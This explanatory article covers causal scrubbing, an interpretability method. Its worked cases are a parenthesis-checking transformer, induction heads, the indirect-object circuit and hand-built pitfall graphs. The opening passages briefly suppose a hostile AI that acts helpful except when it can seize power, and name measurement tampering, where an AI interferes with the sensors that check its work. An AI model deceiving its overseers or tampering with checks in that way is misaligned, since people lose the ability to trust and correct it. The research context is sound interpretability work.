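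The uncertainty remains with either set of figures. Shlegeris would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct at 95%. At the scores obtained, the explanation might be mostly right with minor omissions, or too incomplete to be useful for making AI systems safe. We can't tell which from the percentage, because it doesn't show whether the missing part matters for the intended use.

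Critics have also objected that even a perfect score covers only the inputs in the dataset. One imagined a hostile system that behaves as a helpful assistant except when it has a chance to seize power. On ordinary data, the explanation "it behaves as a helpful assistant" would account for all of its loss. A defender answered that the score is meant to help researchers find explanations of a model's internals, not to detect such a system directly. Those explanations might then reveal what the system would do if it could seize power.

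Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them. Someone with a good explanation might be able to construct inputs that fool the model, or tell which of two mechanisms produced a given answer. Researchers would still use the causal scrubbing score to search for explanations, but would judge the project by its success at the practical task. Developers similarly train language models to predict text, but evaluate them largely on whether they write useful text.

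This would give the results a clearer meaning but would be somewhat less general, since each project would need its own practical task. Shlegeris later went further and advised researchers who work with model internals to measure performance on practical tasks instead of faithfulness. One suggested task was detecting measurement tampering, in which an AI system interferes with the sensors that people use to check its work. Shlegeris still considered the causal scrubbing score the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation covers, "by a pretty large margin".

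## Worked case: a transformer that checks parentheses

A string of parentheses is balanced if every opening parenthesis pairs with a later closing one and none is left over. Redwood Research had already worked out by hand how a small transformer recognises balanced strings. Chan and colleagues then turned that explanation into a series of hypotheses for causal scrubbing, starting with a broad claim and adding detail. The broad claims held up fairly well, but the detailed ones did worse.

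### The model and its data

The transformer has three layers with two attention heads each. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head of the third layer. The input is a string of up to 40 parentheses, with a start marker at position 0, the first parenthesis at position 1, and an end marker after the last parenthesis. Attention runs in both directions, so position 0 can attend to the whole string, and the network outputs its classification there.

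About 92% of the training data was randomly generated strings of even length, with enough balanced ones added to make up about 26%. The rest were special cases, such as strings of odd length, and tricky strings that other models had misclassified. Chan and colleagues tested only on the random strings, where the network is 99.99% accurate. They left out the tricky strings because the network is less accurate on them, and it is easier to explain what a network does well. Each score is an average over 2,000 scrubbed samples, drawn from 100,000 strings.

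### The proposed algorithm

One way to check a string is to read it from right to left and keep track of the nesting depth, adding 1 for each closing parenthesis and subtracting 1 for each opening one. The string is balanced if it passes two tests:

- **Equal-count test:** the depth is back at 0 at the left end, so there are as many opening parentheses as closing ones.
- **Horizon test:** the depth never goes below 0, so every opening parenthesis has a partner to its right.

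Reading from left to right would work just as well. This network probably reads from right to left because it produces its output at the left end.

According to the explanation, the network tracks proportions instead of depths. Let $p_i$ be the proportion of opening parentheses from position $i$ to the end of the string. The equal-count test is then $p_1 = 0.5$, and the horizon test is $p_i \le 0.5$ at every position. The string `)(()` passes the first and fails the second:

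| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parenthesis | `)` | `(` | `(` | `)` |
| Depth, from the right | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| $p_i$ | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0 |

The network also seems to check whether the first parenthesis is an opening one. This check is logically redundant, because if a string has equal counts but starts with a closing parenthesis, the rest has one extra opening parenthesis and the horizon test fails at position 2. But the network appears to combine this check with the equal-count test, and the combination is called the start-and-count test below.

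The explanation assigns the work as follows:

- Head 0.0 computes $p_i$ at every position.
- The MLPs in the first two layers turn these proportions into pass-or-fail features.
- Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the result of the start-and-count test from position 1 to position 0.
- Head 2.1 combines the horizon results from all positions and writes the outcome to position 0.

Before any scrubbing, Chan and colleagues had evidence that this hypothesis was not quite right. They measured the influence of heads 2.0 and 2.1 by keeping one head's output, taking everything else in the final residual stream from random strings, and averaging the model's outputs. Both heads favoured "balanced" on balanced strings, as expected. Head 2.0 should also have favoured "balanced" on strings that fail only the horizon test, but it favoured "unbalanced" on about half of them. Head 2.1 was sometimes wrong on strings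 that fail both tests.

### The results

| Experiment | Hypothesis | Loss ± standard error | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Baseline | Shuffled labels | 4.30 ± 0.12 | 0% | 61% |
| 1a | Heads 1.0 and 2.0 compute the equal-count test, head 2.1 the horizon test | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 88% | 88% |
| 1b | As 1a, with the start-and-count test | 0.30 ± 0.03 | 93% | 91% |
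| 2a | As 1b, specifying the inputs to heads 1.0 and 2.0 | 0.55 ± 0.04 | 88% | 87% |
| 2b | As 2a, with a formula for head 0.0's output | 0.53 ± 0.04 | 88% | 87% |
| 3a | As 1b, splitting head 2.1's input by position | 0.97 ± 0.06 | 77% | 85% |
| 3b | As 3a, with an adjusted proportion | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 84% | 88% |
| 4 | 2b and 3b combined | 1.22 ± 0.07 | 72% | 82% |

### Experiments 1a and 1b: what the three heads compute

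The first hypothesis is that only what heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 write directly to the final residual stream at position 0 matters there. The tester draws a reference string and uses its label. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 each run on a separate string that agrees with the reference on the equal-count test, and head 2.1 runs on one that agrees with it on the horizon test. The other terms in the residual stream at that position come from a random string.

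This recovers 88% of the loss, but the scrubbed model does much worse on balanced strings, where its loss is 1.31, than on unbalanced ones, where it is 0.25. One cause is that when the reference is balanced, the tester can give head 1.0 or 2.0 a string such as `)(()`, which has equal counts but starts with a closing parenthesis. The head's output on that string is evidence for "unbalanced", which is the wrong answer for the reference.

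Experiment 1b replaces the equal-count test with the start-and-count test. Strings like `)(()` are no longer permitted draws for a balanced reference, which should lower the loss, but they are now permitted for an unbalanced one, which would raise the loss if these heads gave only weak evidence against such strings. The loss fell for both groups, from 1.31 to 0.65 on balanced strings and from 0.25 to 0.18 on unbalanced ones, which is good evidence that the heads respond to the first parenthesis.

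Without experiment 1b, nothing about the 88% would have shown that the claim in 1a was wrong. The two versions of the test agree on most strings, so a head seldom receives a string on which the difference matters. To get a rough idea of how seldom, suppose every string has 40 parentheses chosen by coin flips, with balanced strings added until they make up 26% of the data. The two tests then disagree on only about 5% of strings. For a balanced reference, each head would receive a string that starts with a closing parenthesis about 13% of the time. (Both figures would be higher for shorter strings.)

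Experiment 1b gets only 93%, and its errors still fall more heavily on balanced strings, so neither a 12% shortfall nor a higher loss on balanced strings is enough to identify this particular mistake. Chan and colleagues suggest running pairs of experiments that differ only in whether one component is scrubbed. This can show which draws lower the score most.

### Experiments 2a and 2b: where heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information

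Experiment 1b runs heads 1.0 and 2.0 on whole strings, so it doesn't test how they obtain the result of the start-and-count test. Experiment 2a adds the claim that each head depends only on the output of head 0.0 at position 1 and on whether the first parenthesis is an opening one, which reaches the head from the token embeddings (the vectors for the original tokens). The hypothesis covers every route by which this information could reach the two heads, including through the MLPs.

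The tester makes these draws for each sample:

| String | Must agree with | On | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_{\text{ref}}$ | nothing | – | Supplies the label |
| $x_{\text{out}}$ | $x_{\text{ref}}$ | whether the string is balanced | Reference only |
| $x_{2.1}$ | $x_{\text{ref}}$ | horizon test | Input for head 2.1 |
| $x_{1.0}$ | $x_{\text{ref}}$ | start-and-count test | Reference only |
| $x_{0.0 \to 1.0}$ | $x_{1.0}$ | start-and-count test | Head 0.0's output, on its way to head 1.0 |
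| $x_{\text{emb} \to 1.0}$ | $x_{1.0}$ | whether the first parenthesis opens | Embeddings, on their way to head 1.0 |
| $x_{2.0}$, $x_{0.0 \to 2.0}$, $x_{\text{emb} \to 2.0}$ | as for head 1.0 | as for head 1.0 | The same for head 2.0 |
| Five random strings | nothing | – | Unimportant inputs |

The network runs on ten of these strings. The ones marked "reference only" set conditions for later draws, and the tester then discards them. (Under the general algorithm, the draws for the three heads would have to agree with $x_{\text{out}}$ instead of $x_{\text{ref}}$. The average loss is the same either way, because $x_{\text{out}}$ is just a random string with the same label.)

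The conditions are loose enough that $x_{\text{emb} \to 1.0}$ could be `((()` even if $x_{1.0}$ is balanced. This string starts with an open parenthesis but has unequal counts. Head 1.0 then receives information about the first parenthesis from one string and about the counts from another.

The loss rises from 0.30 to 0.55. The published score is 88%, although a loss of 0.55 gives 87%. Chan and colleagues took this result as evidence that the hypothesis is a reasonable approximation.

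They also tested whether head 0.0 matters on these routes by replacing its output with its output on a random string. The scrubbed model still recovered 84% of the loss. They describe this as significantly less than 88%, so head 0.0 seems to carry relevant information. But most of the 88% is not evidence for the claim about head 0.0, because the score is nearly as high when the head's output comes from a random string.

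A fairer scale for this claim would run from the control to experiment 1b, which leaves the inputs to heads 1.0 and 2.0 intact. The control's 84% corresponds to a loss of about 0.69, so experiment 2a recovers

$$\frac{0.69 - 0.55}{0.69 - 0.30} \approx 36\%$$

of the loss at stake. Head 0.0's output at position 1 is therefore part of the explanation, but the hypothesis leaves out or misdescribes much of what the two heads use.

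The control scores so well partly because the results of the other tests are usually enough to predict the answer. The horizon test alone is enough to classify about 91% of the same coin-flip strings correctly. The control keeps that test's result, along with whether the first parenthesis opens.

Experiment 2b adds a formula for head 0.0's output. At an opening parenthesis, the head attends roughly evenly to that position and everything to its right, whether the parentheses there open or close. For each opening parenthesis it attends to, it contributes nearly the same vector $\bar h_{\text{open}}$, and for each closing one a vector $\bar h_{\text{close}}$ that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. (Their cosine similarity is −0.995, where −1 would mean exactly opposite.) Since a proportion $p_i$ of the attention goes to opening parentheses, the output is approximately

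$$p_i \bar h_{\text{open}} + (1 - p_i)\bar h_{\text{close}} \;\approx\; \varphi(p_i) = (2p_i - 1)\,\frac{\bar h_{\text{open}} - \bar h_{\text{close}}}{2}.$$

The formula gives zero when $p_i = 0.5$. Above that, the output points in the "open" direction, and below it in the "close" direction.

Under this hypothesis, only $\varphi(p_1)$ is important. The loss hardly changes. It is 0.53 in the study's results table and 0.56 in its text, which is within the sampling error. If the formula had captured nothing useful, the experiment would have been equivalent to the control, with a loss near 0.69. The result therefore supports the formula for turning proportions into activations. It doesn't add support for the claim that head 0.0 computes the right proportions, because an error there would already have raised the loss in 2a.

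### Experiments 3a and 3b: head 2.1 position by position

Experiments 3a and 3b return to hypothesis 1b for heads 1.0 and 2.0 and add detail about head 2.1. The claim in 3a is that the only information head 2.1 uses from each position $i$ is whether $p_i \le 0.5$. The tester therefore draws a separate string for each position, and each string must agree with $x_{2.1}$ on the horizon test only at that position.

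Two conditions deal with the ends of strings. The string for position $i$ must have at least $i$ parentheses, since otherwise head 2.1 might receive several end markers at once. The string for the end marker must agree on the last parenthesis. Chan and colleagues added the second condition after replacing the input at one position at a time and looking for patterns in the swaps that raised the loss most. They found that the end marker's position carries information about the last parenthesis. Adding the condition lowered the loss by about two standard errors.

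Experiment 3a recovers only 77% of the loss. Almost all of the damage is to balanced strings, on which the loss is 3.61. A single failed position is enough to make a string unbalanced, and head 2.1 concentrates its attention on positions that look like failures. It can also pick up signs of imbalance at positions that pass the horizon test as the hypothesis defines it. If a fraction $q$ of the permitted draws contain such a sign, the chance of at least one among 40 independent draws is

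$$1 - (1 - q)^{40},$$

which is 55% for $q = 0.02$ and 87% for $q = 0.05$. A definition that is right for 98% of draws would thus still produce a false sign of imbalance in more than half of the runs on long balanced strings. In experiment 1b, head 2.1 ran on one whole string, so there was only one draw that could go wrong.

Experiment 3b corrects part of the definition. Head 0.0 also pays some attention to positions on the left, which $p_i$ ignores. Let $b_{i,n}$ be the share of attention that goes to the left of position $i$ in a string of length $n$, as estimated from the head's attention pattern. The adjusted proportion is

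$$p_{\text{adj},i} = b_{i,n}\,p_{\text{left}} + (1 - b_{i,n})\,p_i,$$

where $p_{\text{left}}$ is the proportion of opening parentheses to the left of $i$. Suppose, for example, that $p_i = 0.45$, $p_{\text{left}} = 0.8$ and $b_{i,n} = 0.2$. The position passes the original test, but $p_{\text{adj},i} = 0.52$, so it fails the adjusted one.

This change to the test doesn't affect the algorithm's final answers. The proportion for the whole string, $p_1$, is also a weighted average of $p_{\text{left}}$ and $p_i$, with a weight of $(i-1)/n$ on $p_{\text{left}}$. For positions after the first, the estimated $b_{i,n}$ is always smaller than this weight, so $p_{\text{adj},i}$ gives more weight to $p_i$ than $p_1$ does. If the string has equal counts, then $p_1 = 0.5$, and $p_{\text{left}}$ and $p_i$ are either both 0.5 or on opposite sides of it. In either case, $p_{\text{adj},i}$ exceeds 0.5 exactly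 when $p_i$ does. The original and adjusted tests can therefore disagree only on strings with unequal counts, which are unbalanced anyway.

The adjustment raises the score from 77% to 84%, and the improvement comes from balanced strings. For a balanced reference, the tester can no longer draw a string like the one in the example, which passes the original test at position $i$ but has too many opening parentheses on the left. In experiment 1b, the same adjustment made no significant difference (the loss was 0.33 instead of 0.30). The mistake in the definition became visible only when the hypothesis allowed dozens of draws per run.

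### Experiment 4: the combined hypothesis

Experiment 4 combines the detailed claims from 2b and 3b. This is the hypothesis that scored 72%, worse than a constant guess.

Chan and colleagues observe that its loss of 1.22 is roughly the sum of the losses from 2b and 3b, $0.53 + 0.68 = 1.21$. But both figures include the error already present in 1b. Compared with 1b's loss of 0.30, 2b adds 0.23 and 3b adds 0.38. If the added errors affected the loss independently, the combined loss would be about 0.91. The actual loss of 1.22 suggests that the errors make each other worse. This is plausible for a log loss, since several heads pushing towards the wrong answer in one run can add more to the loss than the same mistakes spread over separate runs.

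Scores generally fall as a hypothesis becomes more specific and permits more swaps. When a whole head runs on one real string, it keeps all the information in that string, including anything the hypothesis omits. When the tester builds the head's input from several strings, only the features the hypothesis names still agree. Loss then increases if those features are slightly wrong or if the head relies on any other relationship. Two further variants of 3a, called 3c and 3d, are exceptions because they made more specific claims and scored higher.

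The hypotheses in experiments 2a, 2b and 4 treat one route between heads as unimportant, which may account for part of the loss. Chan and colleagues have preliminary evidence that head 1.1 detects some failures of the horizon test and copies this information to position 1, where head 2.0 reads it. That would help explain why head 2.0 favoured "unbalanced" on about half of the strings that fail only the horizon test. Under these hypotheses, the tester replaces the information carried by this route with information from a random string.

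The combined hypothesis also doesn't specify how the MLPs turn proportions into pass-or-fail features or which neurons do so, and its account of head 2.1's inputs is especially vague. A more accurate hypothesis could include an estimate of head 0.0's attention at every position instead of treating it as nearly even. It would be harder to read, but Chan and colleagues thought it might help predict which strings fool the network.

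## Worked case: induction heads and indirect object identification

Redwood Research's study of induction heads began with an explanation other researchers had published. In a small language model, that explanation recovered only 35% of the loss. Five rounds of changes raised the score to around 90% and showed what the simple explanation leaves out. One of the discoverers of the indirect object identification circuit later tested that circuit in a similar way, and it too scored well below its published figure.

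### The standard account of induction

Induction means predicting B after a text of the form A B … A. Suppose a text mentions the name "Dursley" twice, and the model receives it as three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". At the second "urs", a good prediction is "ley". Elhage and colleagues explained this behaviour with two attention heads in different layers:

1. At the first "ley", a previous-token head attends one position back and adds the information "the token before this one was *urs*" to the residual stream.
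2. At the second "urs", an induction head in a later layer has a query that matches keys carrying this information, so it attends to the first "ley".
3. The induction head copies "ley" to the output.

On this account, the induction head's queries and values come straight from the token embeddings, and its keys come from the previous-token head.

### The model and the measurement

Redwood's model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. Positional information entered the queries and keys but not the values. The researchers identified head 0.0 as the previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as the induction heads from their attention patterns. They ran the model on web text in 300-token sequences.

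They scored only the predictions that follow certain tokens, chosen because induction tends to help after them. To choose these tokens, they compared two simple predictors. One used only bigram statistics, meaning how often B follows A in general. The other adjusted the bigram probability according to the text so far:

$$P(B \mid A) = \sigma\big(\log P_{\text{bigram}}(B \mid A) - \log P_{\text{bigram}}(\text{not } B \mid A) + \beta(m - n)\big)$$

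Here $m$ is the number of earlier occurrences of A followed by B, $n$ is the number followed by something else, $\beta$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability. A token A made the list if the second predictor's average loss after A was lower by at least a small threshold. The filter did not use the actual next token, so the dataset still contained passages where induction gives the wrong answer. Redwood reports lower scores when the test covers all tokens.

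On the study's scale, 100% is the model's original loss (0.160) and 0% is its loss when the two induction heads run on an unrelated text (0.213). The researchers paired each text with a second text and used that second text for every replacement in all the experiments, which made the scores easier to compare.

### Testing the naive hypothesis

To test the claim about values, the researchers computed layer 0's contribution to them from the partner text and kept only the embeddings from the real text. This recovered 90% of the loss. The same test on the queries recovered 51%.

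The test of the keys was stricter, because it also checked whether head 0.0 behaves as a previous-token head. The partner text supplied the head's attention pattern, as well as the content it read at every position except the previous one. This recovered 79%. Making all three sets of swaps in the same run recovered 35%.

The combined score is close to the product of the separate scores, $0.90 \times 0.51 \times 0.79 \approx 0.36$. For every later hypothesis in the study, the product is within two percentage points of the combined score. This would be expected if each set of swaps reduced the induction heads' contribution by its own factor, regardless of the others. In the parenthesis checker, by contrast, errors in different parts of the hypothesis seemed to make each other worse.

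The low score did not surprise Redwood's researchers. They had described the experiment to some of the people who wrote the original induction heads paper, whose guesses about the result were roughly right. Specialists already expected the simple account to be incomplete. The experiment measured how incomplete it was and located the largest gap in the queries.

### Five refinements

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
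|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Average attention to current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Previous-token and self-attending heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Identity attention for the self-attending heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. Typical and atypical tokens for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

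**Refinement 1** adds the other layer-0 heads. Many of them attend partly to the current token, which changes the residual stream in a predictable way, and the induction heads could have adapted to this change during training. The new hypothesis therefore lets the induction heads use all eight layer-0 heads, but only for what those heads read at the relevant position. The attention weights still come from the partner text, so they are right on average but unrelated to the text at hand. This refinement raised the combined score to 62% and left little to explain about the values.

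**Refinement 2** lets the queries and keys depend on the current token and the two before it. An induction head might respond more strongly to X A B … X A, where two tokens in a row match, than to a match on A alone. It might also favour some B tokens over others. This raised the score to 76%. These three positions were the smallest set Redwood tried that captured nearly all of the effect.

**Refinement 3** addresses heads whose average attention is misleading. Heads 0.2 and 0.5, and to a lesser extent 0.1, often attend to every copy of the current token, such as each earlier "Democratic" when that word appears again. The copies have the same embedding, and the values don't depend on position, so the head's output is the same as if it had attended only to the current position. An attention pattern taken from another text puts much of the attention on positions that hold different tokens in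 this one. The researchers therefore stopped scrubbing the outputs of these three heads and the previous-token head where they feed into the queries and keys. The score reached 91%, but the hypothesis now allowed the four heads to pass on information from anywhere in the text.

**Refinement 4** removes most of that freedom by predicting each self-attending head's output as if the head attended only to the current position, and scrubbing the rest. The queries still scored 97%, one point less than with the heads intact, so nearly everything useful that these heads supply to the queries is the identity of the current token. The combined score fell to 86% because the keys were again treated as in refinement 2.

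**Refinement 5** improves the keys by describing when head 0.0 does not attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, a curly apostrophe takes up two tokens, and the head skips them to attend from "ve" to "I". The researchers called a position atypical in any of these cases:

- The previous token is part of a curly quotation mark or apostrophe.
- The previous token is "a" or "an".
- The current token is a full stop or "to".

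The head's attention at each position then came from another text where that position had the same type. This raised the score for the keys to 94% and the combined score to 89%. The classification is crude because it puts different deviations in one class. For example, the head attends two positions back after "a", but at a full stop it often attends more than usual to the full stop itself.

Refinement 5 is the only hypothesis in the study that restricts swaps based on a feature of the text. The others specify only which information matters.

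### What the extra two points cost

Refinement 3 has the highest score, but it beats refinement 5 by only two points, a loss difference of about 0.001, and makes much weaker claims. Refinement 5 is more informative because its score holds up under swaps that the test of refinement 3 doesn't include. Redwood was satisfied with the 91% score but looked for a more specific hypothesis that scored similarly.

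Redwood acknowledged that none of the hypotheses was fully specific or fully understandable to a person. Even refinement 5 mainly describes where the induction heads get their information. It does not specify how much a match on X adds to a match on A, or which B tokens the heads favour, so someone who knew the whole hypothesis still could not work out by hand where an induction head would attend.

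### The same heads on a stricter measure

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) studied a model of the same design, with the same previous-token head and induction heads. Their method, path patching, is a simpler form of causal scrubbing that only sorts paths into important and unimportant ones. The initial hypothesis explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect and the final one 73.5%. These figures are not directly comparable with Redwood's 35% and 89%, because the team measured the absolute change in loss on each token instead of comparing average losses, and tested all tokens instead of a filtered set.

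One passage in the data shows why the absolute measure is stricter. The text mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. After the second "Newport", the original model wrongly predicts "Folk" by induction. A patched model that is worse at induction has a lower loss on "Jazz". This improvement can offset increases in loss elsewhere in an average, but in an absolute measure it counts as an error in the explanation.

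Besides induction, head 1.5 appears to copy earlier tokens that are generally likely to recur, whatever came before them. The researchers call this "parroting". A hypothesis that used the last three tokens explained about 76% of the effect on text where induction helps, but only 46% on text where copying any earlier token helps. Allowing for parroting raised the overall figure from 55.2% to 73.5%, so some of what the simple account fails to explain in these heads is not induction.

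### Scrubbing the circuit for indirect object identification

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small is far larger. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it works roughly as follows:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before. The induction heads depend on earlier previous-token heads.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John".
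3. The name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Alexandre Variengien, who helped discover the circuit, tested it with causal scrubbing after publication. The paths in the circuit received the real sentence, and all other paths received a sentence from the same template with random names. The measure was the model's output score for the right name minus its score for the other name. Without scrubbing, the difference was about 3.7.

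In the first experiment, Variengien kept the circuit's attention heads, separated by queries, keys, values and position, and allowed every MLP along the circuit's paths. This setup was closest to the original claim, which treated the MLPs as black boxes. The average preference fell to 1.854, or 50% of its original value, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points.

The second experiment tested a stronger claim. Inside the circuit, it kept only direct connections between heads, plus the first MLP where it feeds the name movers' keys and values. It still allowed any route from the embeddings to the heads that detect the repetition, and to the queries of the S-inhibition heads. The preference fell to 0.831, or 22%, with a standard deviation of 64 points.

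The spread is wide, but with 100 sentences the standard error of each average is only about six points, so the two results clearly differ from each other and from 100%. If the values are roughly normally distributed, the scrubbed model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one for about one sentence in five in the first experiment and more than one in three in the second. Variengien did not know what caused the variation but suspected that different names activate different structures inside GPT-2.

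The original test had given the circuit 87%. Variengien offered two reasons for the gap. The first is that resampling does more damage here than the averages used in the original test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* later found the same pattern. The second is that causal scrubbing selects paths instead of whole components. In the original test, a name mover could still receive an induction head's correct output by a route outside the circuit. The second reason is harder to confirm, because ablating individual connections gave higher scores in the later study.

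Variengien concluded that the circuit was probably one of the best small sets of paths for describing how GPT-2 does the task, but that many other paths matter and have no short description. The result lowered Variengien's opinion of the explanation but did not cast strong doubt on the paper's claims. This seems fair, because a circuit that keeps half of the preference captures part of how the model works, though it is less complete than the 87% figure suggested.

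The scrub was also lenient because both sentences came from the same template, so the replacement still contained a repeated name. An omitted path that carried only the fact that a name was repeated would have looked unimportant. The circuit's discoverers had made a similar mistake in an early version of their own test, when they replaced activations with averages over sentences that all contained a repeated name. Removing the heads that detect repetition then had little effect. Omitting heads that lower the right name's score can also help a false hypothesis pass.

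Neither of Variengien's experiments tested what the heads represent, because every important path received the real sentence. Later work with sparse autoencoders revised that part of the account, suggesting that the circuit tracks whether a name comes before or after "and", not simply its position in the sentence.

The task itself can be done with much less machinery. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a symbolic version with six names and a fixed format. One layer with two heads solved it perfectly. One head's output points roughly towards the sum of the two names' embeddings and the other's towards their difference:

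$$(\text{correct} + \text{incorrect}) + (\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}) = 2 \cdot \text{correct}$$

Adhikari argues that broad training may make circuits more complex than a single task requires. The tiny model's data contained only 60 sequences, so results from that model do not show that GPT-2 uses a similar shortcut.

### Induction heads in later research

The two-head account is still the usual starting point. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that the two heads are enough for induction in a two-layer model, but that the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

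Recent experiments support much of the proposed wiring. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer model on English, replaced its vocabulary and embeddings, and trained it again on other English text. The first round of training gave the model a head start in the second. They then transplanted layer 0, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into a model with random weights. After 30 million words of training, the new model had 79% of the head start. A hand-written version of the circuit gave the full head start.

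In one of the four induction heads, 88% of the key came through the two previous-token heads, as the standard account predicts. About 51% of the query came through the first MLP and 18% through a head that attends to the current token, so the embedding was not its main source. This fits Redwood's finding that embeddings alone explained the queries poorly and that self-attending heads supplied much of what was missing. However, the circuit explains only the completion of short, exact repeats.

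Redwood's second refinement also has support. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, studied small transformers trained on random sequences in which each token depends on the few before it. In their account, an induction head gives an earlier position $s$ a weight of

$$w_s = \exp\Big(\sum_{i \in M_s} \beta_i\Big),$$

where $M_s$ is the set of places at which the tokens before $s$ match the most recent tokens, and $\beta_i$ is the importance of a match at place $i$. Suppose the head compares two tokens and both $\beta$ values are 2. A full match then has a weight of about 55, a match on one token about 7.4, and no match 1. The model predicts each token in proportion to the total weight of the positions where it appeared. Partial matches therefore still count, which is useful when the exact context has rarely occurred.

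Heads in a large model also respond to longer matches. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from novels. Of the 107 heads that clearly favoured positions where one token matched, 101 responded at least 1.5 times as strongly to longer matches as to single-token matches.

In larger models, the matched tokens need not be identical. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a head in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the words rhyme. Other heads match words across languages or pair "aunt" with "uncle". The rhyming head differs from an ordinary induction head only in how it chooses where to attend. It still copies the token at that position. A causal scrubbing hypothesis could describe such a head by permitting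 swaps between lines that rhyme, but a hypothesis that only lists important paths could not.

One head can also combine several kinds of match. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave the same model a text about "Aunt Mary Sue" that ended with "Aunt Mary". The attention to "Sue" came partly from the literal match on "Mary" and partly from a separate match between features for the names of aunts and uncles. In a similar text about "Aunt Sally", the researchers suppressed these aunt-and-uncle name features in the keys of the relevant heads. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

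Literal and meaning-based copying can involve different heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found both kinds of head in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. After the literal-copying heads in Llama-2-7b were ablated, the model could no longer repeat nonsense reliably, but it could still translate words, and it paraphrased when asked to copy a sentence. Ablating the heads that copy whole words or concepts damaged translation and left literal copying intact. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9b, another of the four models.

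Induction also depends on attention that responds to the particular text. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) replaced every head's attention in three Pythia models with averages for the tokens involved. This left the loss unchanged early in training, but around the time induction appeared, the original models began to do better than the averaged versions. Redwood used average attention for all the heads in layer 0 in its first refinement, but had to exempt four of them in its third.

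The importance of induction heads is also less certain than it was in 2022. In Oskin's passages, only 1.7% of attention went to the token after the previous occurrence of the current token, excluding attention to "sink" tokens, where heads attend when they have nothing to retrieve. A small share of attention can still have a large effect. Stronger evidence comes from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), which attributes in-context learning mainly to function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task demonstrated by the examples in a prompt. These heads overlap little with the strongest induction heads, although many also score fairly high on measures of induction.

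## How false hypotheses pass, and checks that catch them

In causal scrubbing, a hypothesis loses support if the swaps it permits raise the average loss. But some false hypotheses permit swaps that leave the average loss unchanged, and others permit swaps that lower it, which can offset the increase from a mistake elsewhere. Such cases are hard to recognise in a trained network because nobody knows the right explanation in advance. Scheurer and colleagues therefore tested the method on small hand-built graphs in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023).

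### A sum in 24 orders

One graph adds the first two of four random digits, then the third, then the fourth. The researchers tested 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which the graph might add the digits. All 24 give the right total, but most are wrong about the intermediate sums.

The correct order had a scrubbed loss (here, mean squared error) of 0, while shuffled labels gave 68.2. Swapping the first two digits made no difference, because the intermediate sums stay the same. Otherwise, the loss rose with the number of incorrect additions in the hypothesis. Causal scrubbing therefore ranked the hypotheses sensibly on this task, where the graph makes no errors.

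### Changes that cancel

False hypotheses can pass when the graph makes errors. In one example, the input is two bits and the correct answer is their XOR, which is 1 when the bits differ. The graph returns the first bit, but the hypothesis is that it returns the second.

Under this hypothesis, the tester may replace an input with any other input with the same second bit. The first bit is then random, and so is the graph's output.

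| Input | Correct answer | Graph's output | Original loss | Average scrubbed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The swaps change the loss on every input, but the average stays at 0.5 because increases on some inputs offset decreases on others, which Scheurer and colleagues call cancellation.

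This graph does no better than chance, so they built a second one that does. Its input is a list of numbers whose last element is +1 or −1 with equal probability, while the others are digits from 0 to 9. The task is to add them up, and the graph always gives the sum plus 2, so its absolute error is always 2. The false hypothesis says that the last element is irrelevant, which allows the tester to replace it at random. A quarter of the time −1 replaces +1, and the output happens to be exactly right. A quarter of the time +1 replaces −1, and the error grows to 4. In the remaining half of the runs the element keeps its value. The average error is

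$$0.25 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2,$$

the same as before. Shuffled labels give 6.0, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

A different loss would have exposed the mistake. The original squared error is 4, and the scrubbed one is

$$0.25 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 16 + 0.5 \times 4 = 6.$$

Even then, the percentage would hardly have shown it. For lists of four numbers, shuffled labels give an average squared error of about 55.5, so a scrubbed error of 6 still scores 96%. Squaring doesn't help in the XOR example, because every error there is 0 or 1.

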